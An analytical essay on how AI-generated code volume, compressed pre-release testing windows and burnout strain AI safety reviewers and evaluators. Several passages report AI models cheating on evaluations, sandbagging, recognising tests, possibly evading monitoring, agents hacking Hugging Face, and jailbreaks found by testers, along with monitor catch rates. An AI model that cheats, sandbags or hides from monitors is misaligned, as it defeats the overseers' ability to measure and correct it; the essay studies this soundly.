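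Even a much smaller increase would overwhelm a careful reviewer. Someone who reads 400 lines an hour for two hours a day gets through 800 lines. If 4,000 lines arrive each day, she has to read 2,000 lines an hour or leave 80% of the code unread.

Crunch doesn't solve this problem. If she reviewed code for eight hours a day at the same pace and quality, she would still leave 800 lines unread. At the slower rate that Kemerer and Paulk studied, 4,000 lines would take 20 hours. Moving from 45-hour weeks to 90-hour ones would at best double the time for reading, which can't make up for each engineer producing 45 times as much code. For the same reason, shorter hours alone would not restore careful review. As AI writes more of the code, the amount each reviewer has to read may come to matter more than how well rested she is.

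Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. One of its employees described days when everything breaks, adding, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Engineers who have lost track of their own projects are less likely to notice when a change is wrong.

Newman and colleagues have the best recent evidence on how reviewers are coping. They interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company they do not name, though all four researchers worked at Microsoft at the time. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews, so two hours a day is realistic. Developers complained of larger and more numerous pull requests, pressure to be productive, and authors who took too little responsibility for what their AI tools had written. They said these problems could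 lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews.

Among respondents, 71% agreed and 14% disagreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level questions, such as a program's design and purpose. Some interviewees welcomed this because AI had already dealt with the trivial problems. But reviewers who focus on higher-level questions can miss small faults, such as a misplaced minus sign. The survey collected opinions and did not count missed defects. About 9% of those invited responded, and developers who were frustrated with reviewing may have been more likely to take part.

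Open-source projects have a related problem, because strangers can send them code. Most of the reviewers surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reported more pull requests. About 61% saw low-effort AI submissions from newcomers as a problem, and 26% called it a major one. Employees of an AI lab have more reason to check their work before submitting it, but this may not hold in the last days before a launch.

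AI tools also seem to lead people to take on more work. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months studying a US technology company with about 200 employees. Staff who used AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and let work spread into more of the day, often without being asked. Product managers and designers began to write code, which engineers then had to spend time checking and correcting. The study covered one company and had no comparison group, so some of the change may have had other causes. Still, the findings suggest that a tool that saves time on each task could also lengthen the working day and add to reviewers' queues.

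### Whether automation relieves reviewers

AI can be used to review code as well as to write it. An automated reviewer reads the thousandth change of the week at the same speed as the first. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer now checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before the change can take effect. The company examined past incidents on its claude.ai website and found that this review would have caught about a third of the underlying bugs before they reached users.

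Catching a third of those bugs is a substantial benefit, because all of them had got past the company's checks at the time. But if defects grew in proportion to code, 45 times as much code would bring 45 times as many defects, and catching a third of them would still leave 30 times as many. This calculation is pessimistic, because much of the code may never run in a product and many Anthropic staff think Claude's code is now about as good as their own. The test also covered failures of a website, and a bug that brings down claude.ai is easier to recognise than one that makes an evaluation script count crashed runs as passes. Anthropic gives no figure for false alarms, which would take up some of the time the tool saves.

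*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) finds that project maintainers had a higher overall workload from pull requests after adopting GitHub Copilot Reviewer, a tool that comments on pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub. Contributors opened many more pull requests in the first month, and the average amount of code added rose by 3.8%. The tool may well have made each review easier, but it apparently brought in more work than it saved.

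In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers credited AI review with improving quality and speed, yet those who used it reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. The tools may still help, because developers with the heaviest loads may be the most likely to try them, which would hide a benefit.

Automated tests relieve reviewers more dependably, because they repeat the same check on every change. A test that checks whether the reward code scores a good answer higher than a bad one would catch a flipped sign immediately, but only if someone had thought to write it.

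Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. Reviewers don't need to stay alert for faults that the proof has ruled out, but they still have to check the specification. For example, a proof could show that a sandbox blocks every internet address that is not on an approved list, but not that the right addresses are on the list. Specifications are usually shorter than the programs they describe, so reading them carefully is a better use of a reviewer's two hours. They are much harder to write for properties such as whether a model is honest.

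Some companies do without human reviewers. The software company StrongDM tells its coding agents that people must not review the code, according to Newman and colleagues, while the Debian project requires human review of all pull requests. StrongDM's rule removes tired reviewers, but any blind spots its AI systems share could let defects through.

A less drastic option is to choose carefully which code people read. Interviewees thought reviewers should concentrate on the parts that matter most. The developers in the survey found it most helpful when their organisation supported reviewers properly and when authors did more checking before submitting a change. Newman and colleagues recommend requiring authors to work through an AI review first.

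Choosing the right lines to review could catch many more defects. If the 4,000 lines contain five serious defects, and the reviewer catches 60% of those in the code she reads, she will find an average of 0.6 by reading 800 lines at random. If a tool steers her to 800 lines that contain four of the five, she will find an average of 2.4. The gain depends on how the tool ranks changes. A flipped sign in the reward code can be a one-character change, so a tool that puts the longest changes first would put it near the bottom.

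## Safety evaluations in short testing windows

Evaluators have much the same problem as code reviewers, because a model can produce transcripts far faster than people can read them. Their deadlines are often tighter because the final tests can't start until the model is finished.

### The work in an evaluation

Testing a model for a dangerous ability involves several kinds of work, and extra computing power helps with some of them much more than others.

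| Work | How much more computers help | What takes people or calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| Building tasks | A little | Experts design the tasks and try them out |
| Drawing out the model's full ability | Partly | Evaluators try different tools and instructions and work out why attempts fail |
| Running trials | A great deal | Someone repairs and restarts broken runs |
| Reading transcripts | A great deal, if the automated grader is good | People check what the grader flags and some of what it doesn't |
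| Investigating oddities | Partly | Evaluators decide whether a strange result comes from the model or the test |
| Writing the report | A little | Evaluators agree on conclusions, and the company checks for secrets |
| Fixing and retesting | Partly | Engineers devise a fix, and testers need access to the new version |

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures each model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first get their access to the model working, then use a few practice tasks to choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set. These 1,000 or so runs should take about a day, but software breaks, tasks need repairs, and several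 people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Infinitely fast computers would shorten it by a day, plus any time spent on reruns.

METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks, so learning that a task takes 20 hours requires about 20 hours of someone's time. A developer can do this work months before a model arrives, so a short testing window doesn't necessarily mean that little work went into the tests. But tasks become outdated as models improve, and METR now considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks.

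The choice of scaffold can greatly affect an evaluation's result. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own scaffold and less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, though the two sets of tasks were not identical. A hurried evaluator who tried only the Codex scaffold would have badly underestimated the model.

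Reading transcripts changed the result as well. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and people who read the transcripts judged that 14 were. Counting those 14 as failures reduced the estimated time horizon by about an hour. METR also found seven faulty tasks, and leaving them out raised the estimate by about 45 minutes. Neither correction changed METR's view that the model posed little risk, but both could have mattered for a model close to a danger threshold.

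### The chance of seeing a rare failure

If each trial independently has a probability p of producing a failure, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n trials is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 conversations. A product with 10 million conversations a day would produce 1,000 failures daily. If ten people each spent a 50-hour week reading transcripts at three minutes a transcript, they would get through 10,000 and have a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. Three such weeks would raise the chance to 95%.

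Finding no failures in a week of testing is therefore only modest reassurance. If the true failure rate were 3 in 10,000, the team would still have a 5% chance of seeing none.

If the ten readers work 90 hours instead of 50, they cover 18,000 transcripts and their chance of seeing a failure rises to 83%, assuming they notice every failure in the transcripts they read. If tiredness makes them overlook 30% of failures, the chance falls to 72%, and if they overlook about 45%, they do no better than in a rested 50-hour week. Eight extra readers would provide the same coverage as the overtime without tiring anyone, provided the company could find and train them in time.

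The formula also holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones. If a model fails only in very long conversations, testers who use short ones could read a million transcripts without seeing the problem. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, explaining that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

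### What automated graders add

METR's monitor gives a rough idea of how much an automated grader could improve these odds. It caught 95% of the known cases of cheating in an earlier collection, and in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs it wrongly flagged 13 (3.5%) of the 371 that apparently involved no cheating.

Suppose a grader with the same error rates checks a million transcripts, 100 of which contain the failure. It will flag 95 of those 100, along with about 35,000 harmless transcripts. The ten readers would need three and a half weeks to read all the flagged transcripts. In one week, though, they could read 10,000 of them and find about 27 failures, compared with an average of one in 10,000 transcripts chosen at random.

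That is an enormous improvement, and it supports the argument that automation lets a company test well in less time. Reading the flagged transcripts would still be hard, because only about one in 370 would contain a real failure and people tend to miss things they rarely find.

OpenAI already uses automatic labels to estimate very low failure rates. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, it took past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and labelled the results. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break OpenAI's harassment rules, or roughly 1 in 12,000. When OpenAI tried the method on the previous model, the estimates typically differed from the real rates by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer problems. OpenAI warns that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. The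 method also covers only ordinary ChatGPT conversations without images, so it can't show much about how the model might behave in a long coding task.

Computers can also look for weaknesses. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search for universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting round a model's safeguards that work for many different forbidden requests. The search would take one processor about 80 years, but 10,000 processors could finish it in about three days, which staff could not match by working overtime.

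Automated graders are less dependable when they look for unfamiliar problems. A monitor similar to the one that caught 95% of known cheating caught only 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. It flagged seven GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs for sandbagging, all of them false alarms. Nobody can measure the catch rate for a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. People still have to decide what the grader should look for and read some of the transcripts it does not flag. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) reports that AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating, but METR expects that extending the approach to more capable models will take considerable work.

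### From six months to a few days

The best-known complaints about short testing windows concern OpenAI. In 2024, the company squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week despite complaints from employees, according to a Washington Post report in the Sun Journal that relied on three people familiar with the matter. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and one of the three objected that the company had planned the party without knowing whether the model was safe.

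OpenAI denied that it had cut corners and promised to allow more time in future. A representative of its preparedness team said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but he accepted that the timing was "squeezed" and said the team had concluded afterwards, "Let's not do it again".

The party invitations were probably not as bad as they look, because companies book venues in advance and many of the employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass. Still, a tester who finds a problem after the invitations have gone out has to disrupt a party as well as delay a product. The preparedness team also had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results, so the short testing window affected the approvers as well as the testers.

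A Financial Times report in April 2025 suggested that short testing windows had become normal. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models. Testers of GPT-4 had up to six months before its release in 2023. One person said that testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only two months into testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. A person who knew about the testing of o3, a model OpenAI was about to release, called the haste "reckless".

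OpenAI said that it had automated some of its tests and therefore needed less time. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that the company also pointed to its testing of "near final" models. Testing a near-final version lets evaluators start earlier, but they then have to check whether the last changes to the model affected their results.

The six months spent testing GPT-4 is a long standard for comparison, because its testers probably had to invent many methods that later teams could reuse. Calendar time is also a poor measure of effort, since 50 people can do about as much work in a week as two people can in six months. But the dangerous abilities that emerged after two months of testing are hard to dismiss. Testers with better methods might find the same abilities in days, yet a new model can have new abilities that call for new methods. The reports don't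 give the number of testers or list the tests that OpenAI dropped, which would be much better evidence than the number of days.

### Outside testers in 2025 and 2026

Outside testers have had from less than a week to about a month to evaluate models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most model evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the week or less that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In the summer of 2025, METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release.

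Charnock and colleagues think that testers with one to three weeks can usually find only obvious weaknesses. These testers can use existing tests and standard attacks but seldom have time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. This seems generally right, though a team that tested a very similar model a few months earlier may need much less time.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how quickly a reasonable testing window can shrink. According to its log, METR had access to an early version on 4 November and a later one on 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the later version was final. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November and published the final one on 19 November. The evaluation nominally took two weeks, but the main results came from testing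 done after the bug notice, which arrived only two days before the draft.

The earlier days let METR learn how the model behaved and choose a scaffold. But METR did not manage a like-for-like comparison of scaffolds, and it examined the model's visible reasoning in only 81 transcripts. By the formula above, a behaviour would have to occur in about 3.6% of such transcripts for METR to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. METR said the sample was very small and drew no confident conclusions from it.

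More testing time would not have solved every problem. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and found that the model cheated more than any other public model it had tested with its usual scaffold. The estimate was about 11 hours with cheating runs counted as failures, 71 hours with them excluded, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust. Another month of the same tests would have produced more cheating, so METR needed better tasks, which take time to build but can be built before a launch.

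The access testers get can matter as much as the time they have. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards and let it see the model's unedited reasoning. But METR said testers could not tell from traditional pre-release testing whether future models were just getting better at evading OpenAI's monitoring, because this requires deep access to the company's internal systems. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR said it had made no changes to its conclusions at OpenAI's request, and warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

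Short testing windows are harder to use when models recognise tests. Apollo could not get meaningful results from Claude Opus 4.6 because the model was too aware of being tested. With later early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo found that the model mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model may have noticed tests less often, or it may have noticed them without mentioning it. Telling these apart requires new experiments, the kind of work that testers drop when they have only a few days.

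The tests of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 show why a release schedule should include time for retesting. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version, The Decoder reports. OpenAI said that other outside testers had confirmed that the final safeguards blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The safeguards may well have been sound, and neither article attributes the missed verification to a deadline. But with a few spare days before the release, the institute could probably have tested a correctly configured version.

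The companies' own testers work to deadlines as well. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 included a section headed "On evaluation integrity under time pressure", which suggests its evaluators were concerned about the problem. For its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before staff could use the model more widely as an agent, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A day is very little time to find rare behaviour, but a brief review at this stage can catch problems that a month of testing before the public launch would find only after staff were already using the model widely.

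### Whether a bad result can stop a launch

The benefit of a longer window depends on what the company does with the results. Suppose 5% of new models have a serious flaw, and that a one-week test has a 63% chance of revealing it and a three-week test a 95% chance. In about one model in 60, the longer test would reveal a flaw that the shorter test would have missed. If the company would launch anyway in half of those cases, the extra two weeks would prevent a flawed launch for about one model in 120.

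Longer windows also have drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues note that they delay releases and take up the time of staff who supervise the outside testers. A company may also keep changing the model during a four-week test and release a different version from the one the testers examined. It might therefore be more useful to start early on a near-final model, and set aside several days for the final version and any fixes, than to spend a month on a version that soon becomes outdated.

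Some outside reviewers avoid the deadline by working after the release. METR published its review of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, weeks after the model came out. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and suspected that similar behaviours remained undetected. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes a broader risk assessment that METR has since carried out, from August to October. Reviews like these can examine a model in more depth and influence the next one, but they can't stop a dangerous model from being released.

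Before a launch, outside testers depend on the company to act on what they find. After GPT-5.5's release, Transformer complained that companies had no obligation to listen to these testers. But companies sometimes hold models back, as OpenAI later did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

In April 2024, OpenAI's preparedness team and company leaders agreed that if the tests of GPT-4o turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. This plan was sensible because a worried tester would not have to ask OpenAI to cancel the whole launch, but it could not help with problems that a one-week test was too short to find.

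## Burnout, departures and the loss of safety staff

A tester can recover from one rushed week, but if the company rushes launch after launch, she may stop caring about the work or quit. Long hours therefore change who does safety work. Some people never apply for jobs with such hours (selection), while others take the jobs and then leave (attrition). Both effects are slow, and AI companies publish almost nothing that would let outsiders measure them.

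### Who can work an 80-hour week

An 80-hour week is nearly impossible for someone who has to collect a child from school or look after a parent in the evenings. It also puts off people with good offers elsewhere and people who like to work slowly and check everything twice. Losing these careful workers would especially hurt an evaluation team, though nobody seems to have tested whether they avoid AI labs.

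Erin Reid, a management researcher, studied this sort of filter at a global consulting firm that expected its staff to be available at all times. Her 2015 paper drew on the firm's performance reviews and on interviews with more than 100 people in its American offices. Some consultants worked all hours. Others arranged lighter schedules, for example by choosing local clients, and let their bosses believe they were always working. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women managed this, and their reviews were as good as those of colleagues who did work all hours. People who openly asked for a lighter schedule were more often women, and they tended to get worse reviews.

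So the firm penalised people for admitting their limits, even though it apparently couldn't tell their work from that of people who hid them. If AI labs do the same, they will tend to keep people who hide their limits, which is a bad trait in someone whose job is to report problems. But labs may be better than consultancies at judging output, and long hours are harder to fake when every code change has a timestamp.

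Illness can also make such jobs impossible. IT之家's *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (2026), a summary of a Business Insider article, describes two senior people who stepped back for health reasons. Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive, has a chronic condition that causes palpitations and fainting, and moved from medical leave to a part-time advisory role. Greg Yang, a co-founder of xAI, became an informal adviser after he was diagnosed with Lyme disease. He sometimes slept 12 hours a day without recovering his energy.

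Neither case is good evidence that overwork makes people ill. But someone who needs 12 hours of sleep a night is awake for 84 hours a week, so an 80-hour job would leave four hours a week for everything else. According to the same article, the executives who leave tend to rank below the chief executive, while the chief executives stay. The people who set the pace may therefore be those who tolerate it best, and they could easily underestimate how hard it is on everyone else.

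### What leavers take with them

An experienced evaluator knows which tests have given false results before and why the team rejected an easier method two years ago. Some of this is documented, but people seldom write down the options they ruled out. A paper by Peter Rigby and colleagues, presented in It Will Never Work in Theory's *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss* (2021), cites earlier research finding that developers who take over a departed colleague's code are less productive and more likely to make mistakes.

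When experienced safety staff leave, a lab also loses people with the standing to object. If someone who has tested ten models says a result looks wrong, a manager will probably listen. A tester in her third month may have the same doubt but assume she has misunderstood something. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves in meetings for fear of damaging their reputations. People with a long record at a company presumably have less reason to worry about this.

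A higher exit rate can leave a safety team smaller and less experienced. In a simple model, a team hires 12 people a year and loses a fixed share of its staff each year, so its size eventually settles where departures equal hires. At an exit rate of 15%, it settles at 12 / 0.15 = 80 people, who stay for an average of 1 / 0.15 = 6.7 years. At 30%, it settles at 40 people, who stay for an average of 3.3 years.

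| | 15% leave each year | 30% leave each year | 30% leave, with double the hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires a year | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Staff | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Average stay | 6.7 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |
| Staff with more than three years' service | 51 | 16 | 33 |
| Combined experience | 533 years | 133 years | 267 years |

If hiring stays the same, doubling the exit rate eventually halves the staff and cuts their combined experience by three-quarters. The company can hire more people to get back to 80, but the team will have half the experience it had before and twice as many newcomers to train. The decline is also easy to miss at first, because a team whose exit rate jumps from 15% to 30% still has about 70 people a year later.

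Small specialist groups are more fragile. Suppose only five people understand how a company tests for biological risks. If each has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year, there is about a 3% chance that three or more will leave that year. If each has a 30% chance of leaving, that rises to about 16%. Both figures assume that people decide independently, but colleagues often leave together, which makes a sudden loss more likely.

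The model weights every year of experience equally, which is doubtful in a field where methods from 2022 may already be obsolete. It also leaves out what new hires learned in earlier jobs. Even so, its exit rates are plausible. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80% of its employees for at least two years and OpenAI 67%, equivalent to losing roughly 11% and 18% a year. SignalFire promotes the database behind these estimates as a recruiting tool for the start-ups it funds, so it has an interest in making the figures look useful. The estimates also cover all employees, and safety staff may leave faster or slower than the rest.

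### Turnover and software defects

The best-known evidence that departures harm quality comes from Audris Mockus's 2010 study of a large telephone-switching project at Avaya. Customers were more likely to report defects in software from parts of the organisation that people had recently left, according to It Will Never Work in Theory's *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software* (2011). Newcomers did not seem to increase defects, perhaps because they started on simple tasks. Mockus also noted that these staffing changes were not the main influence on quality.

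It is hard to say how much of the effect was due to lost knowledge. *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects* (Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby, 2015) points out that Avaya was laying people off and experimenting with outsourcing at the time. Layoffs can demoralise the people who stay, and companies may cut deepest in projects that are already in trouble. Either could produce more defects even if the people who left had written down everything they knew.

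*Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software* found, by contrast, that more activity by newcomers was associated with lower quality in the five open-source projects it examined. The two results are compatible if Mockus's explanation is right, because employers can give new recruits easy work, while volunteers largely choose their own. An AI lab in the middle of a sprint may have no easy work to give. If half the evaluation team has left when a new model needs testing, newcomers will have to do it.

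### Burnout and mistakes

People can also stop contributing long before they resign. The World Health Organization defines burnout as the result of chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed. It consists of exhaustion, cynicism or mental distance from the job, and a sense of no longer being effective at it. Fatigue overlaps only with the exhaustion, so a few good nights' sleep may do little for the other two. Cynicism could matter most for safety, because a tester whose last three warnings led to no action may still run every test but not bother to write a fourth warning.

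Most research on burnout and errors comes from medicine, and most of it relies on doctors' self-reports. A 2018 meta-analysis of 47 studies, covering more than 42,000 doctors, found that burnout roughly doubled the odds of involvement in a patient safety incident. But the results depended significantly on whether doctors reported the incidents or hospital systems recorded them. Someone who feels like a failure may remember more mistakes, or judge the same mistake more harshly. Mistakes can also cause burnout, and a study that followed trainee doctors over time found a link in both directions.

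At least one study that looked for errors directly found no link between them and burnout. In that study, Christopher Landrigan, who led the hospital trials of shorter shifts, and colleagues checked the medication orders of 123 residents at three children's hospitals. About three-quarters of the residents met the criteria for burnout, and they made errors at about the same rate as the others. Residents with depression made about six times as many errors as those without it. The team found only 45 errors by these residents, so both results are imprecise. The results still suggest that a company worried about mistakes should pay attention to depression as well as to burnout surveys, in which most of the staff may score badly.

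The case that burnout leads to departures at AI labs is stronger than the case that it leads directly to errors. It is also more intuitive, since people who come to dislike their jobs tend to look for others.

### Stress leave at the UK AI Security Institute

The clearest report of strain among people who test AI models concerns a government body, the UK AI Security Institute. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several institute employees had taken mental health leave or received professional counselling. Four people familiar with the matter blamed the intense testing before each new model's release and the speed at which AI was spreading and improving, according to a Korean summary by 이 (2026), in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사*.

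More testers or later launches would relieve the workload, but they would do little for someone who lies awake worrying about what the models can do. Longer testing might make that worry worse. The report also doesn't say what share of staff took stress leave, so "several" could be unusual or ordinary for a demanding workplace.

Outside testers may not be fresh when a lab's own staff are exhausted, because the institute has to fit its work around launches at several companies and does not choose the dates. If four developers each released six models a year, and each evaluation took two weeks, the testing would fill 48 weeks. The institute would then have almost no quiet periods, even if each company had long ones between its own sprints.

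### Lilian Weng

Lilian Weng's departure from Thinking Machines Lab in July 2026 is more directly connected to a sprint. Weng had founded the start-up with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, and four others. *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026) quotes her farewell note, in which she wrote that "consistent stress and workload" had pushed her "beyond what my health can sustain physically". She had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life. *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles* (Ramesh, 2026) adds that she felt guilty about taking sick leave while colleagues were sprinting to release Inkling, the company's first model.

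爱范儿's *刚刚，北大校友翁荔官宣离职，AI 时代最好的对齐是照顾好自己* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng had considered a narrower role with less pressure, but felt she wasn't doing a job properly unless she could give it all her energy. Offering lighter duties may therefore fail to keep the most committed people, who can find it easier to leave than to do less.

Weng is the kind of person a safety team can't easily replace. After the release of GPT-4, she built OpenAI's Safety Systems team from nothing to more than 80 people. OpenAI lost a safety leader when she first left in 2024, and Huxiu's *翁荔被爆重返OpenAI，24小时前，刚因身体原因从Thinking Machines Lab离职* (2026) attributes that departure to a wish to try something new. When she left Thinking Machines in 2026, she was not leaving a safety team, and she stayed in the industry. Her last day was 28 July, and a day later OpenAI confirmed that she was coming back to lead research that includes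 recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

The quick return led to some scepticism. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) cites her as an example of AI founders who leave sooner than earlier generations did. Huxiu suggests, more kindly, that she wanted to escape a founder's unlimited responsibilities rather than AI research. This seems more likely, given how openly she described her illness. It also implies that she expected a research job at OpenAI to be easier than being a founder, though a former employee there described working at least 70 hours in most weeks.

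By Huxiu's count, 13 of the start-up's original 42 staff had left by then. That is between 20% and 23% a year, depending on the start date used, or about halfway between the two exit rates in the table. Only two of the six founders remained. But two of the others, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, had returned to OpenAI earlier in the year, and nothing in these reports suggests that they left because of the hours.

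### The departures from xAI

All 11 people who founded xAI with Elon Musk had reportedly left by 28 March 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). They included Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety. Wayt reports in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on Grok also left after SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February.

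Musk described some of the exits as part of a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. He also told staff that some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*).

Former employees gave The Verge a different explanation. One called safety a "dead org" at xAI. Another said, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company", and claimed that Musk saw safety measures as censorship. Tangermann quotes both in *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company’s Carelessness*. Although the headline mentions burnout, the two complain about carelessness and endlessly trying to catch up with rivals, and neither mentions long hours.

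Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024, claims in a lawsuit that Ba rejected his safety proposals and fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. According to the suit, Musk expected proper safety testing and Ba ignored Musk's instructions. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that xAI and SpaceX did not immediately comment.

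Kim and the anonymous former employees agree that xAI neglected safety but disagree about who was to blame. All of them may have grievances, and Kim is seeking damages. But if Kim's account is right, xAI did not lose a defender of safety when Ba resigned, whatever Ba's title. Counting departures from senior safety jobs is a poor way to measure lost safety knowledge.

Overwork may well have contributed to the departures. Toby Pohlen looked forward to sleeping more once he had left, and Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, mentions reported tensions over the pace of product development. But money is an equally plausible cause. Several people who left used their proceeds from the SpaceX deal to start companies, and Meta has reportedly offered top researchers as much as $300 million over four years. In November 2026 the company also laid off around 60 people who had worked on Grok's image and video tool,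 according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

### Reasons other than overwork

The safety researchers whose exits drew the most attention mostly left because they disagreed with their employers' strategy or were fired. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team that worked on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". In February 2026, researchers who worked on safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned within days of each other and publicly warned about the risks (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that September because he feared that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*), so shorter hours would probably not have changed his mind.

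OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in the autumn of 2026. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face. The third, Jasmine Wang, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety can catch up. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three say that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI says that they repeatedly broke its rules on sensitive information, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. In either case, the company lost two people with first-hand knowledge of a serious failure. The three also warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues, which would make the remaining staff less likely to object.

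Stated reasons for leaving are unreliable, and can overstate or understate the role of burnout. People may cite poor health to avoid mentioning a quarrel, or cite a principled disagreement because it sounds better than exhaustion. The reasons also interact, since a researcher who doubts her company's strategy may tolerate it for longer if her hours are reasonable.

Even a minor cause of departures can noticeably affect a team's size. If overwork accounts for one departure in five, a team that loses 15% of its people each year would lose 12% without overwork. With 12 hires a year, it would then settle at 100 people instead of 80, and they would stay for an average of 8.3 years.

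### Committed recruits and knowledge that travels

Defenders of intense workplaces can argue that long hours select for committed safety staff, since someone who accepts an 80-hour week to test dangerous models probably cares a great deal about the results. This is plausible, and commitment helps in a job that involves reading many dull transcripts. But long hours also select for stamina, ambition and freedom from family duties, none of which makes a person better at noticing that a test is broken. Weng is clearly committed, and her commitment seems to have made it harder for her to slow down.

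Turnover also spreads knowledge. In 1994, AnnaLee Saxenian argued that Silicon Valley pulled ahead of the technology companies around Boston partly because its workers changed jobs often and took ideas with them. AI safety has similar examples. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, Leike went on to lead safety research at Anthropic, and Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Newcomers from another lab may also notice bad habits that long-serving colleagues have come to accept, as NASA's managers accepted damage to the shuttle's O-rings.

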